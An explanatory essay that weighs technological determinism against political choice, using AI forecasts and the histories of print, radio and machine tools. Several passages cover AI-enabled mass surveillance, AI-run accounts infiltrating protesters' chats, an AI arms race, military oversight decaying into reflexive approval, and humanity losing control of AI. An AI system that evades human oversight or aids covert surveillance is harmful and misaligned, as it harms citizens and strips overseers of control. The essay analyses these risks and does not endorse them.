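# Does Technology or Political Choice Decide Who Holds Power? The Debate over AI and the Record of Earlier Media

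## What is being claimed, and how such claims can be tested

The debate over technology and political power is about why societies change when a new technology spreads and who gains from the change. Historians and social scientists argued in similar terms over the printing press, radio and the internet. People who now forecast the political effects of artificial intelligence (AI) draw on the same arguments, and their forecasts often directly contradict each other.

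### Two claims about AI

One claim is that AI will give rulers total surveillance. The economist Lionel Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, bases it on how much labour surveillance requires. In the last years of East Germany, the political police, the Stasi, used around 90,000 employees and roughly 190,000 informants to watch a population of about 16 million, or about one employee or informant for every 60 inhabitants. An AI system could monitor every citizen's messages and online activity with a fraction of that labour. The journalist James Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, applies the concern to a democracy. He imagines American federal agents who unmask protest organisers by matching anonymous social media accounts with legally purchased data, while AI-run accounts get into the organisers' private chat groups. Ball maintains that the technology for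 this exists and is already widely used. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists mass surveillance, autonomous weapon swarms, personalised propaganda and strategic advice from AI as tools for oppression, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," he writes in a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes.

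Page also sets out the opposite claim, that AI will give citizens expert knowledge. A voter with an AI agent could check a politician's statement against the evidence, and against what the same politician said five years ago, without the time and training that such checks now take. A similar tool already exists for public spending. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched Rosie, a program that searches the expense claims of members of parliament for suspicious items and publishes what it finds. Page also cites an experiment with around 3,000 participants in which people who used AI to look into political questions became better at telling true information from false. Ordinary internet searches produced about the same gains, so the experiment is weaker evidence that AI would be transformative than it first appears.

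*Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay from the newsletter Free Systems, makes the larger version of the argument by comparing AI with the printing press. It argues that print made information cheaper, while AI makes information easier to find, analyse and act on, so AI should have a greater political effect. The essay adds the condition "if we shape it right" and concedes an important difference from print. Many towns could have their own press, whereas a few companies run the leading AI models and can change them remotely.

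Both uses of AI may well spread at once. The two sides disagree about the net result, and each bases its view on its answers to two separate questions. The question of cause is whether technology changes society by its own force or whether rulers, owners and voters decide what it does. The question of direction is whether cheaper information moves power towards citizens or towards those who already rule.

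Two people can agree that AI will strengthen rulers and still disagree about whether anyone could prevent it. In a commentary on interest.co.nz, the political scientist Ian Bremmer treats technology as the cause of two opposite shifts in power, with the early internet favouring citizens and mass data collection later favouring governments and large firms. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* calls AI "a power-enhancing technology" and says the direction of its effect depends on who uses it and what they want. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* mentions both authoritarian mind-control and a remade democracy among the speculations about AI, and remarks that novelists usually handle such visions more carefully than non-fiction writers do.

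### The main terms

Political power is the ability to get the collective decisions one wants, through legal right, force, money, numbers or persuasion. Under this definition, a well-informed voter has not gained power until the information affects a decision. The experiment that Page cites measured knowledge, not its effect on decisions. An elite is the small group whose decisions bind many others: rulers, senior officials, and owners of large firms and media. A medium is a technology for storing or spreading information, such as print, radio, the mobile internet or an AI chatbot.

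Elites use media for propaganda, which is communication by a state, party or other organised interest to move opinion or behaviour its way, whether or not the content is true. They also use censorship, an authority's deliberate restriction of what people can publish or read. Citizens without office or money have mainly their numbers, and large groups face the collective action problem, in which each person gains from a shared effort, such as a protest, but would rather leave the work or danger to others. Some hopes for digital media depend on self-organisation, which is joint action by many people without a standing organisation or leader.

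Technological determinism is the view that technology is the main cause of social change and that society adapts to it. Versions of it appear in the work of Karl Marx, the economist Robert Heilbroner and the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel divides strong determinism into two assumptions. The first is that technology develops by its own laws, with little room for human choice, and the second is that the technology determines its own impact on society. He finds both assumptions among people with opposite views of technology. The French thinker Jacques Ellul feared a world dominated by efficiency, while American advertising agencies in the early twentieth century persuaded the public that new inventions brought social progress.

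Social shaping of technology is the view that people and groups, through their choices, decide which technologies are built, how they are designed and what they do. Van de Poel prefers a middle position, that technology and society change each other. He thinks believers in social shaping overestimate how much anyone can steer a technology, since it can become very hard to alter once organisations, investments and powerful interests have grown up around it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises the opposite view, determinism, in the case of AI. It argues that determinism usefully directs attention to hard limits such as energy supply but understates the role of institutions and interests, and so can miss moments when people might change course.

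### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call a technology inevitable may mean that someone was bound to invent it, that societies were bound to adopt it, or that its effects were bound to follow. Van de Poel collects stock phrases that fit each meaning: "technological progress is inevitable", "new technologies will eventually be used anyway" and "we will need to adapt to new technological realities". He adds the saying that nobody can un-invent a technology, which is usually true but doesn't mean that anyone has to use it.

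In writing on AI, the claim about invention goes back at least to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. According to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Vinge argued in 1983 that a technological singularity, a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them, was more certain than the technical process that would lead to it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later supported this with a general law. He argued that any single technology improves quickly and then levels off, but one that improves faster follows it, so overall progress remains exponential. Such a law is hard to refute because a technology that stalls counts as one more levelling-off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed more modestly that the transformation is likely, provided that present trends continue and superintelligent machines are technically possible. Fisher and Severini conclude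 that these disagreements rest more on views of history than on technical facts about AI.

Claims about the adoption of a technology often turn into claims about its invention. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which industry witnesses frequently suggested that the development of AI was unavoidable. At the hearings, Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a proposed pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." The study takes this as a sign that he believed in technological inevitability, but he may equally have been predicting that companies and governments will not agree to stop, which would be a forecast about political choices. Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, suggests why the choice may be narrow. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a technology only opens a door, but "it's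 military economic competition that forces us through." By contrast, *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) criticises the way AI is entering healthcare, policing and finance with little democratic oversight, as if nobody had made a political choice.

The surveillance forecast depends most on the claim about effects. A government may buy a monitoring system but lack the officials to act on its output, or a court may forbid its use. Someone can think such systems were certain to be invented and still think their effects are open, as Amodei seems to. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, like one by Sam Altman of OpenAI, presents the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of tasks) as the natural outcome of human progress. This reading of the essays' rhetoric is open to dispute, since the subject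 of Altman's sentence about turning sand into computer chips is "we". But if it is right, Amodei holds that the technology is coming regardless. He also holds, as The Decoder reports, that democracies should refuse those uses of it that would make them resemble autocracies, advice that makes sense only if governments can choose.

### Why the question is hard to test

If a country gets radio and has a dictator ten years later, radio may have helped him, but so may a lost war, a depression or a new constitution in the same decade. It is hard to separate these causes by studying that country alone. In Germany, radio was spreading while the economy collapsed and the Nazi party rose. Bremmer's account has the same problem. He links the spread of communications technology to the fall of the Berlin Wall, but in 1989 the Soviet economy was also failing, the Soviet leadership had decided not to send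 in troops, and very few East Europeans had used the internet.

Comparing places instead of periods does not remove the problem. Rich regions tend to get new technology first, and their politics may differ from those of poor regions for other reasons. Elites also choose when and where to adopt technology. Page describes a study of Chinese government purchases of facial recognition technology, which found that local unrest increased demand for it. A researcher who saw only that cameras and protests occurred together might conclude that cameras provoke unrest, when officials had bought them in response to it.

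AI presents a further obstacle, which van de Poel takes from a 1980 book by David Collingridge. While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know what it will do to society. By the time they know, it is so entrenched that changing it is difficult or impossible. This is a good practical reason to study older media, whose effects have had time to appear.

### Natural experiments and instruments

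Ideally, a researcher would give radio to towns chosen by lottery and withhold it from the others. Governments rarely introduce a medium that way, so researchers usually rely on natural experiments, which are studies of events that exposed some people or places to something and not others, for reasons close to chance.

Two invented towns, Aston and Burley, each have 10,000 voters and a similar mix of incomes and trades. At the last election before radio, the governing party won 40% of the vote in both. The government then builds a transmitter and broadcasts propaganda. Aston lies on open ground and receives the signal, while a hill blocks it from Burley. At the next election everyone votes, and the party wins 46% in Aston and 42% in Burley.

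Radio may not explain all of the party's rise from 40% to 46% in Aston, because the party also gained in Burley, where nobody could hear the broadcasts. Something else, perhaps a good harvest, must have raised its share there from 40% to 42%. If the harvest had the same effect in Aston, the party would have reached 42% there without radio. The broadcasts would then account for the other four percentage points, or 400 of Aston's 10,000 votes. Two towns would not be enough in practice, because a popular local candidate in Aston could produce the same gap. Researchers use hundreds of places and check that voting trends were similar in those with and without the signal before the broadcasts began.

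This gives the effect of being able to receive the signal. Finding the effect of listening takes another step. Say that half the voters in Aston own a radio. Comparing them with their neighbours who do not would mislead, since the owners chose to buy one and may already have been richer or fonder of the government. Researchers therefore look for an instrument, which is a factor, such as distance or lightning, that affects who gets a technology but has no other effect on the outcome. In the example, the hill is the instrument. Its absence raises the number of listeners in Aston from zero to 5,000 and the government's vote by 400. If the broadcasts affected only the people who heard them, they persuaded 400 of the 5,000 listeners, or 8%.

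The calculation holds only if the hill affected votes through radio and "in no other way". If the hill also cut Burley off from the main road, its trade might have suffered, and its voters might have blamed the government. The estimated effect of radio would then include a difference caused by the road. Data can make such an explanation more or less plausible but seldom rule it out, so most disputes over studies of this kind are about the instrument. A smaller problem is that listeners may have passed on what they heard to neighbours without a set. If so, the 400 votes came from more than 5,000 people, and eight in a hundred is too high.

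### Reading the results

Studies usually state effects on votes in percentage points. A rise from 40% to 44% is four percentage points, but it is also a 10% increase, because four is a tenth of forty. A headline that uses the 10% figure makes the same result sound much larger.

Opinion surveys use different scales, so researchers compare effects by converting them into standard deviations, which measure how widely answers are spread. Suppose a survey asks people to rate their trust in the government from 0 to 100, and the answers have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. If the answers form a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie between 30 and 70. A broadcast that raises the average by four points has an effect of 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to above about 58% of it. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation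 of 1.5, a shift of 0.3 points would be an effect of the same size. A drawback of the conversion is that the result depends on how much people's answers vary. In a country where the standard deviation on the 100-point scale was only 10, the same four-point rise would be an effect of 0.4, even though opinion had moved no further.

### The limit of local comparisons

Comparing places inside one country shows a medium's local effect, but not its effect on the whole political system. Suppose the extra votes that radio brings in towns like Aston win the government a narrow national election, and it then closes every opposition newspaper by law. The hill keeps the radio signal out of Burley, but the law applies there too. If losing the newspapers adds 20 percentage points to the government's vote in both towns, the gap between them is still four points, and the comparison misses radio's much larger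 effect.

The error can also run the other way. Opposition parties may notice what is happening in Aston and send their best speakers there, or buy airtime themselves, until the national balance is back where it started. Dafoe stresses in his interview with 80,000 Hours that history is more than the sum of everyone's efforts, because a change in one part of a system may be offset by changes elsewhere. He points to Germany and Japan, whose economies returned to their pre-war paths within a decade of the devastation of the Second World War. The same limit applies to studies of print, radio and the internet whenever they compare towns or districts under one government. Comparing whole countries would capture the nationwide effects, but countries differ in their wealth, wars and laws, and they are not separated by chance as the towns were by the hill.

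## The case that technology drives social change

Discussions of technological determinism often begin with Marx's remark in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord," while the steam-mill brings the industrial capitalist. Marx was arguing against the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, who treated economic categories as expressions of timeless ideas. Marx held that these categories belong to particular ways of producing things and disappear with them. In his view, when people acquire new means of production, they change how they earn a living, and with it all their social relations.

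The same book describes how machines can have political effects that nobody planned. Machinery separated spinning from weaving, so that a spinner could work in England and a weaver in the East Indies. Factory owners bought machines to make cloth, but large factories also brought together crowds of workers who did not know one another. These workers competed for jobs but shared an interest in wages, and being in one place made it easier for them to organize. They formed associations, which began by defending pay and later took up politics.

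Marx did not think machines caused all of this alone. He wrote that people produce their social relations just as they produce linen, and he thought the capitalist class had to smash the feudal state and its laws before it could rule. Most commentators now deny that he was a technological determinist, though a minority defend that reading. His remark about mills also leaves much unexplained, including why the steam-mill came after the hand-mill and how a machine could impose a social order.

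### Heilbroner and the order of inventions

The American economist Robert Heilbroner argued in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) that productive technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, a society cannot reach the steam-mill without first passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without first mastering electricity. He pointed out that separate inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, which would be surprising if discoveries came at random. He also saw few sudden leaps, noting that nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. And he thought many scientists would be willing to predict, in general terms, what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

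Heilbroner explained this order by the limits on what people know and what they can make. A steam engine requires some knowledge of how steam expands and the ability to cast large iron cylinders accurately. Hero of Alexandria devised a small steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. Even in the eighteenth century, James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder. An industry also depends on other industries for parts, so it cannot get far ahead of them.

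These limits explain well why some inventions could not have come much earlier, but they are weaker evidence for a single path. Heilbroner supports his case by quoting the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and argued that such clusters must have a cause. The cluster suggests that the time for flight had come, but not which of the 21 means people would build or who would pay for it. The order of invention also applies better to inventors than to later adopters, since a country can now import solar panels without ever having had a steam-mill. Heilbroner knew of no empirical studies of the question and offered his evidence to show that his case was plausible, not to prove it.

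He answered the other problem by arguing that a technology requires a certain kind of workforce and supervision. Medieval craftsmen could work at home or in a small workshop, at hours that varied with the season. The steam-powered factory needed less-skilled workers, all on site while the machinery ran. Masters who worked beside their men gave way to managers in charge of many workers, and more intricate production required more elaborate controls.

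Heilbroner saw that this did not prove Marx's claim. The self-described socialist Soviet Union had a technical base like that of old-fashioned capitalism. He thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill brings the industrial manager rather than the industrial capitalist. He also thought no one could say whether the computer would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar", though it would surely bring technicians and bureaucrats. On this account, we can infer from technology that large organisations will need people to run them, but not who will appoint those people or whom they will have to obey, which is a large omission when the question is about political power.

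Other qualifications in Heilbroner's 1967 essay are stronger. Japan had women office workers but hardly any typewriters, which counts against the claim by some engineers that the typewriter brought women into offices. France and then England introduced interchangeable parts, but the system failed in both for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Heilbroner therefore recommended "soft determinism", a phrase he took from the philosopher William James, in which technology and society act on each other. He moved further in that direction in a 1994 chapter, "Technological Determinism Revisited".

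Heilbroner kept the claim that once markets determine which machines people build and adopt, technical change reaches everyone as an impersonal force, and a government committed to leaving markets alone does little to soften it. He confined the problem of determinism to a period in which societies had released technical change but had only rudimentary means of controlling it. He therefore thought stronger public control could end this force.

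### Innis on durable and portable media

The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis argued more specifically that media affect who rules. In *The Bias of Communication*, Innis (1949) distinguished heavy, durable media, which preserve knowledge over time, from light media, which carry it over distance. Portable media suit an empire's administrators, who need to send orders and records over long distances, while durable media suit priests, who need texts that survive for generations. A group holds what Innis called a monopoly of knowledge when it controls the medium or a script that takes years to learn.

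Innis's clearest case is the change from papyrus to parchment. Roman officials governed a vast territory using papyrus, which was light but fragile and came from a small area, mainly in Egypt. Parchment, made from animal skins, lasted much longer, and Christians bound it into books that were convenient for consulting long scriptures. Any farming region could produce it, so small libraries could exist across Europe without a central supplier. When the spread of Islam cut off papyrus exports, parchment replaced papyrus in the west, and the Church gained control over much of what people could know. Old texts had to be copied from papyrus rolls into parchment books, and the copyists favoured Christian writings over pagan ones. Innis regarded this as thorough censorship. It worked partly through neglect, since a text could disappear if nobody copied it.

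The theory fits other cases less well. In Egypt, Innis associates stone and hieroglyphics with an absolute monarchy, and papyrus with the monarchy's decline and the rise of the priests. In Rome, he associates papyrus with the emperor's bureaucracy. The same light medium accompanied a loss of royal power in Egypt and an expansion of central administration in Rome. Innis also gives another possible cause for the Egyptian change, the priests' discovery of the solar year, which probably happened at about the same time. The theory rests on a handful of civilisations, each changing in many ways at once, and none offers a way to isolate the medium's effect as the hill that kept radio out of Burley did.

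Innis was more cautious than his reputation as a determinist suggests. He wrote that long use of a medium will "to some extent" determine the character of the knowledge it carries, and he also described societies shaping their media. The Greeks, for example, had a strong tradition of spoken poetry before they had a script, and when they borrowed an alphabet, they used five of its letters as vowels to fit it to the sounds of speech. His examples support the modest claim that a medium makes some ways of ruling easier than others.

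### Competition as the mechanism

Neither Innis nor Heilbroner fully explains why rulers would accept a technology that threatened their position. Some of Innis's own examples suggest that rulers who did without new weapons risked losing to rulers who had them. The Hyksos, invaders with better weapons, held Egypt from about 1660 to 1580 BC. Egypt's rulers then took up the horse and the light chariot, drove the Hyksos out and built an empire. The Assyrians later dominated their neighbours with heavier horses and iron, which the Hittites had developed.

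Dafoe turned this kind of pressure into a general theory, which he called "military-economic adaptationism", in his 2015 paper on technological determinism. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might gradually lose influence to AI, summarises his argument. Groups are free to choose their technology and how they organise themselves, but some choices produce more wealth or military strength than others. The groups that make those choices conquer their rivals, outgrow them or frighten them into imitation. After enough time, the groups that remain have mostly adopted the more powerful technology and the social arrangements it requires, whether or not anyone wanted this outcome or believed in progress.

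Two invented rival states, Arden and Brell, each have a yearly income of 100 and spend a tenth of it on their armies. Factories would raise economic growth from 1% to 3% a year, but they would empty the villages and weaken the landowners. Arden builds factories, but Brell's landowners refuse them. After 40 years Arden's income is about 326 and Brell's about 149, so Arden spends 33 on its army and Brell 15. Brell can still match Arden by raising its military spending from 10% of its income to 22%, but after 80 years it would need to spend 48%.

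Brell's landowners had a real choice, and they may never regret the one they made. Their grandchildren have worse options. They can build factories late, impoverish the country to pay for its army, or wait for Arden to invade and build the factories itself. Whichever happens, there will probably be factories on both sides of the border a century later.

The example also shows when the mechanism should work. Dafoe's main condition is scale, because competition constrains outcomes over large areas and long periods. Over a few years, or within one firm or town, people can make uncompetitive choices and survive, so studies in the social construction of technology, which follow how groups shape particular designs, rightly find a great deal of choice. Competition must also be severe. If an ocean or a powerful ally protected Brell, or if factories added only a tenth of a percentage point to growth,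 the landowners could resist the change much longer. Finally, the advantage must depend on the social change. If Brell could buy Arden's weapons with money from its mines, it might keep its villages as they were.

Japan and China faced pressure of this kind in the nineteenth century. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers had tightly restricted foreign contact for more than 200 years. A new government took power in 1868 and began to build modern industry and a modern army. China faced similar threats from Western powers but made comparable economic changes about three decades later, after losing a war to Japan. Both countries came under pressure to industrialise, as Dafoe's theory would predict, but the theory explains much less about why Japan responded sooner. Dafoe is concerned with periods long enough to make a 30-year delay seem minor, even though it lasted most of a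 working life for people at the time.

### The AI race

The same mechanism underlies the most serious argument that nobody can stop AI's development. If one company or country slows down, its rivals continue, so restraint changes little except who gets there first. Political leaders already describe AI as such a contest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) records Donald Trump declaring that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States is leading China and everyone else. His statement is a reason to want to win, but it does not show that the United States cannot slow down. If the country is ahead, as he says, it has more room to slow down than its rivals do.

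The argument is much stronger if the winner could dominate the loser. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) identifies this as one of the assumptions behind calls for the United States to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. It quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". On these assumptions, no government could tolerate a rival developing such AI first. A country that fell behind might have months to reconsider, rather than the decades Brell had.

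*The Manhattan Trap* also describes a future in which AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. The leading state would then not necessarily gain a decisive advantage, and a government could delay a dangerous system for a year of testing without risking defeat. So the claim that nobody can slow down alone depends heavily on a forecast of how suddenly AI will add to military power.

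Competition may also affect how armies use the systems they have. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rapid but prudent adoption is critical to a nation's strength, but that humans must still oversee key military decisions. It warns that officers may come to approve a machine's recommendations by reflex, clicking "accept, accept, accept", because events move too fast for real oversight. If Dafoe is right, an army that stops to check will be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, so the two sides may not keep their checks for long, even if both want to.

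Critics of the race answer that it would harm everyone in it. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions used to justify racing also make it extremely dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race could encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and that humanity could lose control of AI. These are good reasons for rivals to stop together, but weaker evidence that one could stop alone, because each may still fear being the only one to leave a race that harms them all.

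The fear that a rival will develop a technology first can be mistaken. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, which told President Franklin Roosevelt that atomic bombs might soon be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. The letter helped to bring about the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb before Germany did. But Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) points out that Germany never mounted a sustained effort, and argues that warnings can start the races they describe. On AI, *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) mentions researchers who think that others have overstated China's progress to promote an arms race. A determinist can answer that a state which waits for proof may find out too late. Even so,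 better intelligence or inspections can correct a mistaken belief about a rival, whereas they could do little about a law of technological development.

### Whether competition selects a social order

The main objection to Dafoe's mechanism is that competition selects for power, but more than one kind of society can be powerful. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for over 40 years. Both had heavy industry, nuclear weapons and large bureaucracies, but private owners ran most American factories and the state ran Soviet ones. Someone who predicted in 1900 that both would industrialise could not have inferred from that who would own the factories or whether elections would be free.

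Determinists can reply that some social orders are more effective than others, so competition selects among them too. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". They add that even an apparently beneficial invention could reduce well-being if it made unequal states more competitive. For example, if AI gave an advantage to governments that watch their citizens closely, such governments might spread.

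The reply is sound in principle, but the Soviet case suggests that this selection can be slow. The Soviet state lasted about seven decades, and competition with the West was only one of several reasons it collapsed. China, also under a Communist party, has since become one of the world's strongest economies. If rivalry takes generations to remove a less effective system, and leaves more than one standing, it does little to determine what a parliament can do about AI in the next ten years.

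The mechanism is also weaker where rivals are few and can agree. Among 40 states, one breaking an agreement may be enough to force the rest to follow. Arden and Brell could both promise not to build factories, and each would see the other's chimneys long before those factories could fund a larger army. Real rivals have done this. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, and the treaty lasted 30 years. That year they also signed a ban on biological weapons. The Soviet Union secretly broke it, and this was harder to detect because satellites could photograph missile sites but not the inside of a laboratory.

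*Why do we need social singularity?* cites the historian Alex Roland, who argues in *War and Technology* (2016) that military technologies are not inevitable and that people can resist the forces behind them. But the article adds that the success of the Manhattan Project helped to create a military-industrial complex, in which firms, laboratories and officials depended on further spending of the same kind. AI has only a few leading developers, so an agreement to slow down would need fewer signatories than most treaties. It would achieve little, though, unless each developer could check what the others were running in their data centres.

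## The case that political choices drive social change

A machine can usually be designed in more than one way, even if competition explains why armies and firms want more powerful ones. Scholars who emphasise social shaping study why one design succeeded and who chose it. Many argue that people with money and authority chose the design that suited them, so a technology's apparent effects are partly the effects of that choice.

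### The social construction of the bicycle

In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker proposed a method for studying such choices, which they called the social construction of technology. Their best-known example is the bicycle. The penny-farthing, whose rider sat above a huge front wheel, was almost impossible for a woman in a long skirt to ride. But it suited the young, well-off men who rode it, because they valued speed and thrills more than safety. To them, the modern bicycle, with its chain and two equal wheels, was not the obvious improvement it now seems.

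Pinch and Bijker begin by identifying the groups with an interest in an invention and the problem each group wants it to solve. They use the term "interpretative flexibility" to describe how one object can mean different things to different groups. Some cyclists welcomed the air-filled tyre because it gave a smoother ride, while others thought it ugly and likely to skid. Pinch and Bijker then examine how the disagreement ended, which they call "closure". Cyclists with air tyres began winning races, and people who had cared little about a smooth ride accepted the tyre because it was fast.

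The method requires researchers to explain successes and failures in the same way. They cannot say the modern bicycle won because it was better, since riders disagreed about what "better" meant. But the tyre shows a limit of the approach. Riders decided how much speed mattered, but no group decided that air tyres would be faster. Cyclists could also buy a different machine, whereas factory workers usually have to use what their employer buys.

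### Noble's machine tools

The historian David Noble (1979), in *Social choice in machine design*, examined how American industry automated machine tools, which cut metal into parts. Skilled machinists traditionally guided these tools by hand. After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to record instructions that a machine could follow.

General Electric and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing back the tape produced identical parts. The machinist still supplied the skill, and the method needed no programmers or computers, so it seemed well suited to small workshops.

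Numerical control did not need a machinist to make the first part. Programmers turned a blueprint into a mathematical description of the part, then into a path for the cutting tool, and finally into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. The idea came from John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades. He won a US Air Force contract in 1949 and passed most of the research to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which demonstrated a machine in 1952.

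Manufacturers showed little interest in numerical control at first, and until 1953 only one machine-tool builder put its own money into it. In 1955, when the only complete numerically controlled machine was still in the MIT laboratory, promoters of the technology got the Air Force to order such machines for its stockpile. The Air Force paid to buy, install and maintain more than 100 of them in its contractors' factories. By 1959 the military had spent at least $62 million on numerical control. Builders competed to meet the Air Force's technical requirements and had little reason to make a cheaper machine for anyone else.

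The Air Force also promoted a programming language called APT, which could describe very complex parts but needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers. Companies that wanted military contracts had to use it. According to Noble, this held back simpler languages for a decade and shut out firms that could not afford APT.

Noble attributes the rejection of record-playback partly to managers' desire to control their workers. Machinists could set the pace of work, and many held back output to protect their piece rates or avoid layoffs. General Electric began its automation project soon after the 1946 strike, the biggest in its history, and kept the project secret. After a demonstration of record-playback, one visitor asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do." A General Electric engineer later told him that numerical control put the process "firmly in the hands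 of management".

These statements are good evidence that some managers wanted control, but weaker evidence that this wish decided the outcome. Noble acknowledges that record-playback could not make the most complex aircraft parts, and that numerical control was expected to save more on templates and wages. He says he emphasised control because other accounts usually left it out.

Managers gained less control than they had hoped. Tools wore down and castings varied, so somebody had to watch the machine and correct it. Many firms first gave the job to unskilled workers, then found they needed skilled ones. Operators often turned the speed dial down to 70% or 80% of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130%, while others locked the dials, which prevented the adjustments needed to produce usable parts.

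Noble also compared a General Electric plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, with a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway. The two had similar products, workforce sizes and computerised machine tools. Managers at Lynn did not let operators edit programs, while operators at Kongsberg did so routinely. A Kongsberg programmer told Noble that "the operator knows best". The Norwegian metalworkers' union, which had hired a computing institute in 1971 to study the new systems, won the right to take part in decisions about them. Noble warned that Kongsberg was unusual even in Norway. The comparison supports his claim that power relations affect how people use a machine, but it also weakens the idea that a machine's design determines who controls the work.

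### The economic reply to Noble

The economic objection is that numerical control spread because it was useful, whatever its first buyers wanted. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Automation After the Assembly Line*, agree with Noble that the priorities of the Air Force and the MIT scientists produced a machine too expensive for most businesses. But in the late 1960s, Japanese toolmakers, supported by their government, began to sell cheaper ones. American machines used sensors to check the position of the cutting edge. The Japanese left out the sensors and assumed the tool had moved as instructed, which was too imprecise for aircraft but adequate for many other products. US Air Force subsidies do not explain why ordinary factories bought these machines.

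Small workshops had their own reasons to buy programmable machine tools. In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, the president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, wrote that the machines suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, which were too small to justify a specialised machine and too large to make profitably by hand. In his experience, the machines worked well only under an experienced machinist. Kuttner also claimed that small workshops owned about 90% of them. The journalist James Fallows replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the numerically controlled equipment. The same plants had 60% of all machine tools, so by then the technology was no more concentrated in large plants than other machine tools were.

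Historians disagreed about Noble's fuller account, *Forces of Production* (1984). According to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, Merritt Roe Smith praised the book for its research but criticised it for neglecting economic explanations. The labour historian David Brody called its approach dogmatic, although he shared Noble's interest in workers' control of the shop floor.

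Part of the dispute is hard to settle because control can itself be profitable. If operators run a machine at 70% of its programmed speed, a manager who can raise the speed to 100% gets about 43% more output, as long as the parts are still usable. An economist could call this cost reduction and Noble could call it a transfer of power, and both would be right. Noble objects that the economic label hides how the saving came about.

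*Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, a revised version of the paper by Boustan and her colleagues, compares industries by how exposed their usual tools were to computerisation. Between 1970 and 2010, more exposed industries raised their productivity and cut production jobs, but union members were shielded from the losses. This fits Noble's view that bargaining power matters. The study cannot show whether record-playback would have done as well, because nobody invested as much in it.

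### Winner on the politics of artefacts

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) agreed that people should look for the interests behind a technology, but thought that stopping there implied that "technical things do not matter at all". He distinguished technologies that people arrange in a way that favours someone from technologies that seem to require a particular political order.

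Winner's clearest example of a deliberate arrangement is Cyrus McCormick II's farm-machinery factory in Chicago. In the mid-1880s the company installed moulding machines there at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines made worse castings than skilled workers did, at a higher cost, and the company abandoned them after three years. By then McCormick had used them to replace the workers who had organised a union. Efficiency alone is a poor explanation for installing them.

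A technology can favour some people without anyone having planned it. California's mechanical tomato harvester reduced costs by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. Winner blamed a long-standing tendency of agricultural research at public universities to serve large businesses, rather than a plot.

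His other category is what he called inherently political technologies, which require or strongly suit certain relations of power. Atomic bombs, he argued, need a strict chain of command because an unauthorised launch could be catastrophic. He also quoted the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who claimed that safe reliance on nuclear power might be possible only in totalitarian states. Countries such as France have since relied heavily on nuclear power and remained democracies, so Hayes's claim was much too strong. The argument about the bomb is more plausible, but it applies to the people who handle the weapon and does not show that the whole country must be a dictatorship. This part of Winner's essay comes close to technological determinism.

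The essay is best known for a story about the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Winner wrote that Robert Moses, the official who directed much of New York's public building, had them made too low for buses in order to keep poor and black people away from Jones Beach. His source was Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, which relied on interviews with an engineer who had worked for Moses and a regional planner, who spoke almost half a century after the events.

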